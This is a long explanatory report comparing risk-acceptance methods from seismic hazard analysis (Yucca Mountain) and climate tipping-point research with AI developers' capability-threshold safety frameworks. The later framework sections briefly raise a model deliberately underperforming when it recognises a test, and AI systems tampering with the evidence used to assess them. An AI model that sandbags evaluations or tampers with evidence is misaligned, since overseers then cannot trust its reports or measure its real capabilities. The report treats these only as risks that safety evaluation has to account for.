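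The design formula therefore uses estimates of shaking only down to an annual probability of one in 100,000, although applicants must also report the shaking at one in a million. Structural engineers separately assess what the building can withstand. They can test equipment on a shaking table well beyond its design level, but AI developers have no such test for whether a dangerous answer would lead to mass deaths.

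The NRC marked the 2007 guide for revision after a review in 2021, and a new draft accompanies a proposed rule that would match seismic design to the harm a reactor could cause. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026) supports this approach, which would let small reactors with little radioactive material meet less demanding requirements. A related part of the proposal would generally exempt applicants from analysing accidents that begin with an event expected less than once in a million reactor-years.

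### Yucca Mountain and impossible shaking

Analysts for Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the designated site for the country's high-level radioactive waste, had to consider much rarer events. A repository might have to last 10,000 years. Limiting the chance of an event to one in 10,000 over that period means limiting it to one in 100 million per year, but the mountain is only about 10 million years old.

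Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues (2013), in *Extreme Ground Motions and Yucca Mountain*, describe what happened. The site's 1998 hazard analysis was the first at SSHAC Level 4 and the most complex that anyone had attempted. It took three years and several dozen scientists, engineers and analysts. When analysts later extended its mean hazard curve to very low probabilities, they got these results:

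| Yearly chance of stronger shaking | Peak acceleration | Peak velocity of the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3 g | 3 m/s |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 g | 6.5 m/s |
| 1 in 100 million | 11 g | 13 m/s |

A velocity of 13 metres per second is about 47 km per hour. No earthquake recording had come close to the highest of these figures, and most qualified seismologists thought them physically impossible.

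The problem came from extrapolating the ground-motion models far into their tails. Large earthquakes on the main faults near the site occur about once in 50,000 to 100,000 years. To find the shaking with a yearly chance of one in 100 million, analysts therefore need the strongest 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 of the motions that such an earthquake could cause. The models use a lognormal distribution, which has no upper limit. The strongest 1 in 2,000 motions are at least seven times the median if the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.6, and at least 14 times the median if it is 0.8. Experts disagreed about this spread, and at very low probabilities the models with the largest spread dominated the mean.

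Analysts can't fix this by cutting off the distribution two or three standard deviations above the median. Hanks and colleagues found no analysis that justified such a cut, and the recorded data follow the lognormal shape at least that far, so the limit had to come from physics.

Andrews, Hanks and Whitney (2007), in *Physical limits on ground motion at Yucca Mountain*, calculated a limit on ground motion at the site by simulating nearly the worst earthquake the local fault could produce. In the simulation, the fault slipped by 15 metres, more than twice the largest slip known from any comparable earthquake, and its seismic waves reinforced one another at the repository. The horizontal velocity was 4.3 m/s if the rock stayed elastic and 3.6 m/s if it could yield. More extreme assumptions about friction could raise the elastic figure by a third, to about 5.8 m/s, still less than half the 13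 m/s from the hazard curve. Other groups repeated simplified versions of the calculation with their own software and got similar answers.

### Evidence from rocks that never fell

A physical limit shows what can't happen. Researchers also looked for evidence of what hadn't happened, as part of a five-year, $5 million programme.

Underground nuclear tests nearby provided a comparison, because the ground close to an explosion can move at 5 to 10 m/s, similar to the speeds in the 1998 analysis for the rarest shaking. A test in 1968 shattered a bluff about 1.5 km away and threw down boulders five metres across. The steep west face of Yucca Mountain shows no comparable damage. Boulders can lie on its slopes for hundreds of thousands of years, but researchers found only about half the volume that slow weathering alone should have left there in 100,000 years.

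The rock at repository depth also contains many natural cavities, which formed as volcanic ash cooled about 12.8 million years ago. Engineers tested large samples to find how much strain would damage the rock, then calculated what shaking would cause that strain. Because the cavities show no earthquake damage, Hanks and colleagues think it unlikely that the rock has ever moved faster than 1 to 2 m/s.

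The most direct challenge to the hazard curve came from precariously balanced rocks, which moderate shaking would topple. For each rock, researchers estimated how much shaking would knock it over and how long it had stood in its fragile position. They dated nearby surfaces by measuring chlorine-36, which builds up in rock exposed to cosmic rays. They asked how far the 1998 mean curve would have to be lowered to give the rock even a 5% chance of surviving until today.

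The 3/*p* rule applies here too, with years in place of tests. A rock that has stood for 70,000 years is evidence, at 95% confidence, against a toppling rate above about one in 23,000 per year. The 1998 curve implied that an earthquake would topple Tripod, a stack of rocks about 1.5 metres tall, about once in 900 years. Tripod has probably been fragile for 60,000 to 75,000 years, so the curve would have to come down by a factor of 22 to 27 to satisfy the rule. The researchers analysed five rocks and stacks in this way and found factors from about 5 to 39.

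Researchers could only study rocks that survived, but that can't explain the result. If the 1998 curve and the estimated ages were right, even the rock with the weakest conflict would have had only about a one in 10 million chance of surviving. The estimated ages are a more serious weakness, because dating a rock's surface is much easier than finding out when the rock became unstable. If the rocks have been precarious for only 15,000 years, which Hanks and colleagues consider an absolute minimum, the conflict is much weaker.

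A rock that is still standing can show that a hazard curve is too high, but not that it is too low. A fallen rock might show that past shaking was strong.

Hanks and colleagues concluded that the 1998 mean curve significantly overstated the hazard, even at yearly probabilities between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, partly because newer ground-motion models predict weaker shaking. This is worrying for AI because such a careful elicitation could be wrong by a factor of ten or more at probabilities similar to the proposed limits. The error was on the safe side, but the SSHAC process does not guarantee that.

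### Critics of seismic hazard analysis

Other critics worry more about hazard estimates that are too low. Stein, Geller and Liu (2012), in *Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it*, made this case after the 2011 Tohoku earthquake in Japan, which was much larger than the area's hazard map had predicted. Stein and Friedrich (2014) give two more examples. The 2010 Haiti earthquake, which killed more than 100,000 people, occurred on a fault that a 2001 map showed as low hazard. The 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, caused much stronger shaking than analysts had predicted for the next 10,000 years. Stein and Friedrich complain that governments base costly decisions on these maps although nobody has objectively tested their predictions.

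Mulargia, Stark and Geller (2017), in *Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?*, argue that PSHA rests on assumptions that conflict with earthquake physics. Critics have also objected to logic trees, arguing that weighting experts' guesses doesn't make up for missing knowledge. Mulargia and colleagues conclude that no existing method produces reliable estimates of earthquake hazard. They regard protection against earthquakes as an inherently political tradeoff, and want officials and stakeholders to take responsibility for events that exceed the safety criteria.

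Several seismologists have replied. Frankel disputed the 2012 paper in *Comment on "Why earthquake hazard maps often fail and what to do about it"* (2013). *Comments on 'Why is Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA) still used?'* (2018) discusses a disputed example, a fault zone off southern Japan with a historical record of repeated great earthquakes. An earlier study of that zone examined whether analysts could make reasonable estimates without assuming that a fault produces a "characteristic" earthquake of roughly the same size each time. If they can, an objection to that assumption doesn't refute the whole method. The Global Earthquake Model Foundation, a non-profit that produces hazard maps, defends the method as practical and theoretically sound in its *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (2016).

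A list of surprises is weak evidence against a probabilistic map. If 1,000 towns each have a one in 10,000 chance of extreme shaking every year, and are far enough apart to be independent, one of them should experience it every ten years on average. Someone who looks only at that town will think the map failed. A fair test would be to choose the sites in advance and count how many have shaking above the predicted level. If a map gives each site a 10% chance of this in 50 years, about a tenth of independent sites should have it in that time. If half did, the map would be wrong.

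This answers the argument from individual disasters, but not the complaint that hardly anyone has done the test. For the shaking that matters to reactors, which has a one-in-10,000 chance of being exceeded each year, even 1,000 independent sites would produce only about five exceedances in 50 years. The research at Yucca Mountain partly supports the critics, since the mean curve failed once geologists found a way to test it. But it also shows that testing is sometimes possible, and Hanks and colleagues called fragile rocks and similar features the only way to validate hazard curves over long periods.

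### What AI developers cannot borrow

AI developers could adopt much of the SSHAC process. They could separate proponents from evaluators, let reviewers comment before the estimate is final, and publish the whole range of results along with the mean. Other parts of the practice depend on features of earthquakes.

Seismologists work with acceleration, a physical quantity. A value of 0.30 g means the same thing in Nevada and Japan, and engineers can measure how much acceleration a valve or a wall will withstand. An AI benchmark score has no such fixed meaning. If a model scores 20% higher on a virology test, it isn't known whether an attack becomes more likely, or by how much.

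Earthquake analysts have an instrumental record. In one part of the Yucca Mountain research, scientists used data on 3,374 earthquakes in continental crust to study how much stress earthquakes release. Large earthquakes are rare, but they arise from the same physical process as small ones, and analysts know roughly how the frequencies of the two are related. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between small misuses of AI, such as a jailbreak that produces a dangerous recipe, and an attack that kills thousands.

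Finally, the ground preserves independent evidence for a very long time. The west face of Yucca Mountain has changed so little that a map from a million years ago would look much like today's, so a rock that has survived there for 70,000 years is evidence about the next 10,000. A frontier AI model may be obsolete within a year, long before anyone could collect a comparable record. If a developer's experts overstate or understate the risk by a factor of 25, there is no equivalent of Tripod to check their estimate against.

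## Climate tipping points and the use of probability bounds

A climate tipping point is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system reorganises, often abruptly or irreversibly. Scientists who estimate the chance that warming will cross one have even less to check their estimates against than the geologists at Yucca Mountain did, so some give a lower and an upper bound instead of a single probability.

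A much-studied example is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries warm, salty surface water north. In the North Atlantic the water cools, becomes denser, sinks and flows back south at depth. The circulation partly sustains itself, because the salt it brings north helps make the water dense enough to sink. If rain and meltwater dilute the surface, less water sinks, the currents bring less salt, and the surface water becomes lighter still. Beyond some point this feedback could shift the circulation to a much weaker state. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies*, part of a 2025 report led by the University of Exeter, lists likely effects including much harsher winters in northwestern Europe and disruption of the West African monsoon.

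*Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on a June 2026 workshop of 61 experts. They broadly agreed that the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) will weaken as the planet warms, but not on whether it can tip under realistic emissions. Direct measurements cover only about 20 years, and the evidence that the AMOC collapsed completely in the distant past is weaker than scientists once thought.

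Climate models also disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC) would collapse abruptly. In *Reversible Atlantic overturning despite continued Greenland ice sheet melt*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) warmed a simulated Earth by up to 10 °C. The AMOC weakened steadily, to levels that count as a collapse under common definitions, but recovered promptly when the simulated planet cooled. Other models show an abrupt collapse. Lohmann (2026) points out in *Predicting tipping points* that forecasters of earthquakes or market crashes can test their methods on past events, but nobody has yet observed human emissions tip a climate system.

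### What 43 scientists were willing to bet

In 2005 and 2006, Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009) sent an interactive questionnaire to climate experts for *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*. Of the 52 who took part, nine declined to estimate any probabilities. The other 43 chose the events they knew about, and the study reports their answers on five:

- The AMOC largely shuts down, with at least an 80% drop in the deep water flowing over the ridge between Greenland and Scotland.
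- The Greenland ice sheet melts until the island is largely ice-free.
- The West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrates and leaves an archipelago.
- At least half of the Amazon rainforest turns into seasonal forest, savannah or grassland.
- The Pacific shifts towards lasting El Niño conditions.

An ice sheet can take many centuries to melt, so the experts estimated the chance of triggering each event, which means starting the change or making it inevitable. They considered three warming scenarios to 2200: less than 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C, and more than 4 °C above the temperature in 2000. The world had warmed by about 0.6 °C by 2000, so the same temperatures measured from pre-industrial times would be about 0.6 °C higher.

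Each expert gave a lower and an upper probability, which Kriegler and colleagues interpret as betting prices. An expert with a lower probability of 0.2 would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. With an upper probability of 0.7, the same expert would sell such a ticket only for 70 cents or more, and would neither buy nor sell at prices in between. Bounds of 0 and 1 express complete ignorance, because the expert wouldn't bet at any price.

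A probability interval has a lower and an upper bound but puts no weights on the probabilities between them. Someone who instead considers every probability from 0.2 to 0.7 equally credible has an average of 0.45, and would bet exactly like someone who is sure that the probability is 0.45. Averaging therefore hides how little the first person knows, which the bounds of 0.2 and 0.7 would show.

A third of the intervals covered at least half of the range from 0 to 1. Experts set the lower bound at zero in 71% of cases for the low-warming scenario, but in only 10% for the high-warming scenario.

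For each event, the researchers then averaged the best-qualified experts' lower bounds and upper bounds separately. They had no record of the experts' past performance on which to base weights, and saw little justification for equal weights. So they also let each expert's weight vary between zero and twice an equal share, and used the weights that gave the lowest lower bound. Suppose four experts give lower bounds of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the average is 0.25. Giving half the weight to each of the first two experts and none to the others reduces the average to 0.05, the lowest possible value.

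Finally, the researchers calculated the chance of triggering at least one of the five events. This chance is at least as high as that of the most likely event, however the events are related. They also used the experts' views on how one event would affect the others, such as whether melting in Greenland would weaken the AMOC.

| Warming above the 2000 level | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, least favourable weights |
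|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 to 4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| More than 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

The upper bounds were close to 1 in every case except low warming with equal weights, where the figure was 0.86.

### What a lower bound can support

Suppose a government will tolerate at most a one in ten chance of triggering any of these events. Under medium warming, even the lowest lower bound is 0.16, so every probability in the range exceeds the government's limit. A best estimate of 0.16 would be much weaker evidence, because a critic could accept it as a reasonable guess and still think 0.05 equally reasonable.

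The bounds were also high enough to challenge existing economic work. One well-known assessment had put the chance of losing a quarter of world output at 1.2% for 2.5 °C of warming and 6.8% for 6 °C. Kriegler and colleagues concluded that their results don't support treating tipping points as low-probability events, but acknowledged that the economic losses from tipping are uncertain.

A risk can be shown to be acceptable only if the upper bound on its probability is below the limit, and here nearly all the upper bounds were close to 1. A risk fails the acceptance criterion if its whole probability interval is above the limit, passes if the whole interval is below it, and remains undecided if the interval includes the limit. AI forecasts can easily give an undecided result. For example, the outbreak estimates that Parry and colleagues collected fell on both sides of a one in 10,000 limit.

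The bounds also depend on who was on the panel. The participants were volunteers, and people who worry about tipping points may have been more likely to volunteer. Four of the 22 experts who responded on the AMOC thought it inappropriate to give a probability, and one reason given was that the event was remote. Leaving such experts out probably raised the average. The researchers argue that experts who doubted an event could set their lower bound at zero, and many did.

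Other fields have since accepted bounds as an option. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018), for example, lets experts give bounds in place of a single probability.

### Likelihood, confidence and how people read them

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, expresses probability ranges in words. Its main likelihood terms have fixed meanings:

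| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high, expresses confidence in a finding, based on how good the evidence is and how well different lines of evidence agree. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, cite an IPCC judgement that uses both scales, rating an AMOC collapse this century "very unlikely (medium confidence)". Likelihood and confidence can change separately. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2026) notes that the IPCC's latest assessment still found no abrupt collapse this century in its models but no longer had high confidence in that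 result.

This system has two weaknesses when used in an acceptance criterion. Its lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers every probability below 1%, so it includes both one in 200 and one in a million. Medium confidence also has no numerical meaning, so a reader can't tell whether it raises the upper bound of "very unlikely" to 15% or to 40%.

The IPCC has a category of low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, which covers events whose probability is low or not well known but whose effects could be severe. A collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a standard example. The category allows assessments to include such events even when nobody can estimate their probability. But its name suggests that their probability is low, when in some cases it is only unknown.

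Many readers misinterpret the IPCC's likelihood terms. Budescu and colleagues (2014) showed sentences from IPCC reports to members of the public in 24 countries and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. People generally gave figures closer to 50% than the official definitions, so they took "very unlikely" events to be more probable than the IPCC meant and "very likely" events to be less probable. Printing the numerical range next to the term reduced the difference but didn't eliminate it. When an AI developer describes a risk as "very low" without defining the term, readers can disagree even more about what it means.

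### Temperature limits as surrogates

Climate policy mostly avoids stating an acceptable probability of harm. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments agreed to hold warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5 °C. This temperature limit is a surrogate criterion, since outsiders can check whether warming has exceeded it but can't observe the chance of disaster it allows.

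To estimate the chance that a given level of warming will cross a tipping point, an analyst needs a probability distribution for the temperature at which each system tips. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management* (2018) made such estimates and found that they changed with the assumed distribution. One of its tests treated every threshold for the Greenland ice sheet between 1 and 4 °C as equally likely, which gives 2 °C of warming a one in three chance of crossing the threshold. If the most likely threshold is instead 3 °C, and the probability falls linearly to zero at both ends of the same range, the chance is one in six. With a peak at 1.5 °C, it is nearly one in two. The same temperature limit can therefore allow different risks, and the available data don't show which distribution is right.

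The threshold estimates have also changed. According to *Tipping points ahead?*, scientists initially thought that warming might have to exceed 5 °C to trigger tipping points, but newer assessments put some thresholds at 1 to 2 °C. Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence for individual systems, and the 2025 report revised some of their figures.

| System | Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) | Global Tipping Points (2025) |
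|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.5 °C (range 1 to 2) | 1.2 °C (range 1 to 1.5) |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C (range 2 to 6) | 1.5 to 2 °C |
| AMOC | 4 °C (range 1.4 to 8) | Uncertain; it may already have passed its tipping point |

The newer Amazon range includes the effects of land clearing, which may explain part of the difference. The world has warmed by about 1.4 °C. According to the 2025 report, coral reefs are virtually certain to tip even if warming stabilises at 1.5 °C, so governments could meet the Paris goal in full and still lose most of them.

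For the AMOC, temperature may be the wrong quantity to limit. In *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026) raised carbon dioxide at different speeds in the same climate model. When it rose by 0.5 parts per million a year, the AMOC remained stable up to 5.5 °C of warming. At 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the current rate of 2.6, the AMOC began to collapse at about 2 °C. The deep ocean had time to adjust along with the surface in the slow simulation, but in the fast one the surface water became lighter too quickly and stopped sinking.

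This result comes from a single model. The researchers added a constant flow of fresh water to correct a known bias, and that flow brings the simulated AMOC closer to collapse. With a smaller flow, the AMOC recovered under an emissions scenario that otherwise made it collapse. If the mechanism is real, though, a world that warms rapidly to 2 °C and stops there could be in more danger than one that warms slowly to 3 °C. A capability threshold for AI could fail similarly if the danger also depends on how quickly a model spreads and how much time defenders have to prepare.

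### The dispute over early warnings

A measurable warning sign would reduce the need for expert opinion. The usual candidate is critical slowing down. A stable system returns to its normal state after a disturbance, and as it approaches some kinds of tipping point, it returns more and more slowly. If *α* is the rate of return and *σ* the strength of the random disturbances, the variance of the system is approximately

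*σ*² / 2*α*,

so halving the rate of return doubles the variance. Successive measurements also become more alike. Researchers can look for both changes in historical data without knowing where the threshold is.

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen went further and estimated a date. The AMOC has been measured continuously only since 2004, so they used sea surface temperatures in part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. They found that variance and similarity had risen, fitted a simple tipping model, and extended it forward. Their current estimate is 2065, with a 95% range of 2037 to 2109. They explain in their *Author Correction* (2025) that fixing an error in their code moved the date by eight years.

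The range covers uncertainty within the model, but not the possibility that the model is wrong. The researchers subtracted double the global average temperature change from their North Atlantic data to remove the effect of global warming. When they subtracted only the change itself, as an earlier study had done, the estimate moved to 2123.

*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components* (Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for predicting when the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) will tip. The method gave a tipping date for all 10,000 simulated records from a system that couldn't tip. With other temperature datasets and other proxies for the AMOC, it gave dates from the 2000s to beyond the year 4700. Accounting for uncertainty in the data gave a range from 2050 to never.

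Ben-Yami and colleagues still give some weight to early warnings. They think the evidence that the AMOC has lost stability is much more reliable than any predicted tipping date, because it requires fewer assumptions. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen acknowledge that the real uncertainty is larger if their model is wrong, but argue that the stakes are too high to ignore the signs.

Other researchers have looked for warning signs based on ocean physics. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) uses the amount of fresh water that the AMOC carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, and concludes from reconstructions of the present ocean that the AMOC is heading towards tipping. In a later simulation, described in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream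 jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites show a northward drift since 1993 but no such jump.

Recent work has mostly weakened the case for the statistical signals. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) found that the standard indicators had no predictive skill 200 years before tipping in its simulations. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025) shows that they may not distinguish a coming partial collapse from a full one. The experts at the 2026 workshop broadly agreed that such signals are "not yet fit for purpose", partly because of false alarms. A regulator could reasonably treat the signals as a reason for concern, but they don't narrow the probability of collapse enough to test it against a limit.

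### Deciding with a range of probabilities

When the interval includes the limit, someone still has to decide. Three kinds of rule are available:

- Judge each option by the worst probability in its range.
- Require robustness, which means choosing an option that does reasonably well at every probability in the range.
- Apply a precautionary rule, which requires action against any severe and plausible harm, whatever its probability.

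Flood engineers often use something close to the first rule. According to *Economic analysis of adaptive strategies for flood risk management under climate change* (2015), they typically design defences for plausible high-end scenarios, which costs more than designing for a milder scenario.

Suppose a city faces a flood that would cause £50 billion of damage, and specialists put the chance of it over the next few decades at between 1% and 20%. A barrier would cost £2 billion and prevent all the damage. Higher embankments would cost £0.8 billion and reduce the damage to £10 billion. These are the expected total costs at the two ends of the range:

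| Option | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No new defences | £0.5 billion | £10 billion |
| Higher embankments | £0.9 billion | £2.8 billion |
| Barrier | £2 billion | £2 billion |

The worst-probability rule favours the barrier because it is the cheapest option if the chance is 20%. A robustness rule might require an option that never costs over £1 billion more than the best alternative. The barrier fails because at 1% it costs £1.5 billion more than doing nothing. The embankments pass because they never cost over £0.8 billion more than the best option. Neither rule is mistaken. The worst-probability rule protects against the most dangerous possibility, and the robustness rule also counts the money the city would waste if the danger turned out to be small.

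A precautionary rule would also favour the barrier, even if its price rose to £12 billion. At that price, the worst-probability rule would switch to the embankments because it still compares costs.

The first two rules are equivalent when the only question is whether one risk meets a fixed limit, because every probability in the risk's range is below the limit exactly when the upper bound is. An AI regulator that asked for "robust" compliance with a limit of one in 10,000 would therefore be applying a worst-case rule.

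The main objection to worst-case rules is that they can forbid every option. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this argument against strong versions of the precautionary principle. For example, a strict precautionary rule forbids reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, because doing so might cause severe and unforeseen harm. The rule also forbids not doing so, because continued warming might cause the AMOC to collapse. A numerical limit can have the same effect. A government that accepted only scenarios with an upper bound below one in ten would have to reject all three in the Kriegler study, including the one with the least warming.

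The objection applies to rules that compare each option with an absolute limit. A rule that compares the options with one another always permits at least one, even if all of them are dangerous. An AI developer using such a rule would have to estimate a range for withholding a model as well as for releasing it, since a delay might leave defenders without a useful tool.

Comparison doesn't prevent disputes over where the range should end. In the flood example, lowering the upper bound from 20% to 10% would reduce the worst-case cost of the embankments to £1.8 billion, and the worst-probability rule would no longer favour the barrier. An outsider could easily check that arithmetic, but would need the specialists' reasons to judge whether 20% or 10% was the right upper bound.

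## Capability thresholds in company frameworks and law

Frontier AI developers mostly avoid disputes over the upper bound of a probability by limiting what a model can do. Anthropic published the first safety framework built on capability thresholds in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on these frameworks.

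### From a harm scenario to a safeguard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contains a typical threshold, for weapons that amateurs might make. It has five steps:

1. Harm scenario. Someone with ordinary scientific training makes a biological or chemical weapon and kills a large number of people.
2. Necessary ability. Lack of expertise stops most such people, so a model becomes dangerous when it can "significantly help" those with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and use it.
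3. Tests. Anthropic checks whether the model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. If so, it carries out a comprehensive assessment.
4. Safety margin. The model must be far enough below the threshold that only surprising advances in improving it after training would take it across.
5. Safeguards. Above the threshold, Anthropic must protect the model against persistent misuse and against non-state thieves who want its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

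Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It did this with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, applying the stronger safeguards without having established that the model needed them. This default protects the public when evidence is missing, but not if misleading evidence makes a model seem less capable than it is.

The first problem is that a framework may leave out a dangerous scenario. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a plan to keep cyber operations under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for this. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring a danger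 to be measurable keeps the thresholds testable, but it leaves dangers that nobody can measure yet without a threshold.

The ability a threshold measures may also not be the one attackers lack. OpenAI's o3 matched teams of virologists on a written test, yet novices in Active Site's experiment did no better in the laboratory with AI than without it. If hands-on skill is the barrier, a threshold based on written questions is too strict for novices, though it could still be too lax for a trained technician who lacks only a design. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026 to fit the danger better. The threshold now depends on whether a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists.

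Tests can understate a model's ability. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that some of its early evaluations left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It considered the risk of a large underestimate low, but such omissions can matter a lot. If a model completes a task in 20% of attempts and the user can recognise a good answer, ten independent attempts succeed with a probability of

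1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

A tester who allowed one attempt would report a 20% success rate, while an attacker who kept trying would succeed 89% of the time. A model that recognises a test might also underperform deliberately.

The safety margin has become harder to check. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that combines extra computation with better algorithms. Anthropic later found that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that buffer. In October 2024 it replaced the figure with informal estimates of how further progress would affect results, because it thought evaluation science was too immature to support a precise figure. It was probably right, but outsiders no longer had a number to compare with the evidence. Version 2.2 of the policy also called for a new comprehensive assessment only after a fourfold increase in effective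 compute or six months of other improvements. A model that needed three times as much effective compute to reach a threshold could therefore cross it before the fourfold trigger applied, although a company officer could order an assessment sooner.

Finally, a threshold determines when a company needs safeguards, but those safeguards may not work. Anthropic expects its current protections against amateur weapon-makers to be adequate but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

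### What would settle the wording

Anthropic kept the phrase "significantly help" in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest version listed on its policy page on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical model could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm", according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). For biological and chemical weapons, High means giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets its first threshold for such weapons at uplift that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

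| Developer | Phrase | Observation that would help | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "significantly help" | Success rates of novices with and without the model | How large a difference is significant |
| OpenAI | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | The same comparison, with the control group limited to 2021 tools | How large a difference is meaningful |
| Google DeepMind | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | The same comparison, plus how many people would try and how many deaths would follow | How much additional harm is too much |
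| OpenAI, on safeguards | "sufficiently minimize" the risk | How often skilled testers get past the safeguards | How often is too often |

Active Site's experiment is the kind of observation the first row requires. If its 153 participants were split about equally, the 95% range for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a fall of roughly nine percentage points to a rise of six. A rise of six points would nearly double the 6.6% success rate of the novices without AI. So the experiment found no benefit but can't exclude one that many people would call significant. A larger trial could narrow the range, but it couldn't show whether a model had crossed the threshold until the company specified how large a difference counts.

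Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, which combines probability and severity. It is also the hardest to test, because capability tests cannot measure how many people want to carry out an attack.

OpenAI said its 2025 revision set stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the change, describes the proposed measures against misuse as reasonable but says it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". An auditor could confirm that OpenAI had installed a filter and measure how often testers got past it, but still not know whether the result met the requirement.

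*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks, using 65 criteria based on principles from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated a quantitative risk tolerance or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

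These scores measure documents, so a company could be more or less cautious than its score suggests. It could also raise its score by publishing a probability target that nobody can compare with evidence. Still, the result on risk tolerance means that outsiders mostly couldn't learn how much risk these companies accept, let alone whether they stay within that limit.

### Anthropic's retreat from "acceptable levels"

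Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It listed the safeguards that each threshold required and presented them as enough to make the risk acceptable, but never defined acceptable levels numerically. For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, for instance, the minimum was security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the weights.

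Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, lists in separate columns of its main table what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The earlier policy had combined the two. Security against states moved into the industry column, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters, access controls and measures against theft. It also began publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

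Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The first is that overall risk depends on every developer. If one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The second reason, as Williams and Freund describe it, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Third, Anthropic found it too rigid to prescribe lists of safeguards for abilities that no model yet had.

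The earlier policy listed required safeguards, but the industry recommendations now call for a "strong argument" from the developer. If a model could significantly help amateurs make weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the product or stealing the weights. If AI could automate AI research, the argument also has to cover attackers backed by leading states and malicious employees, including the chief executive. The developer also has to consider whether the AI systems themselves have tampered with the evidence.

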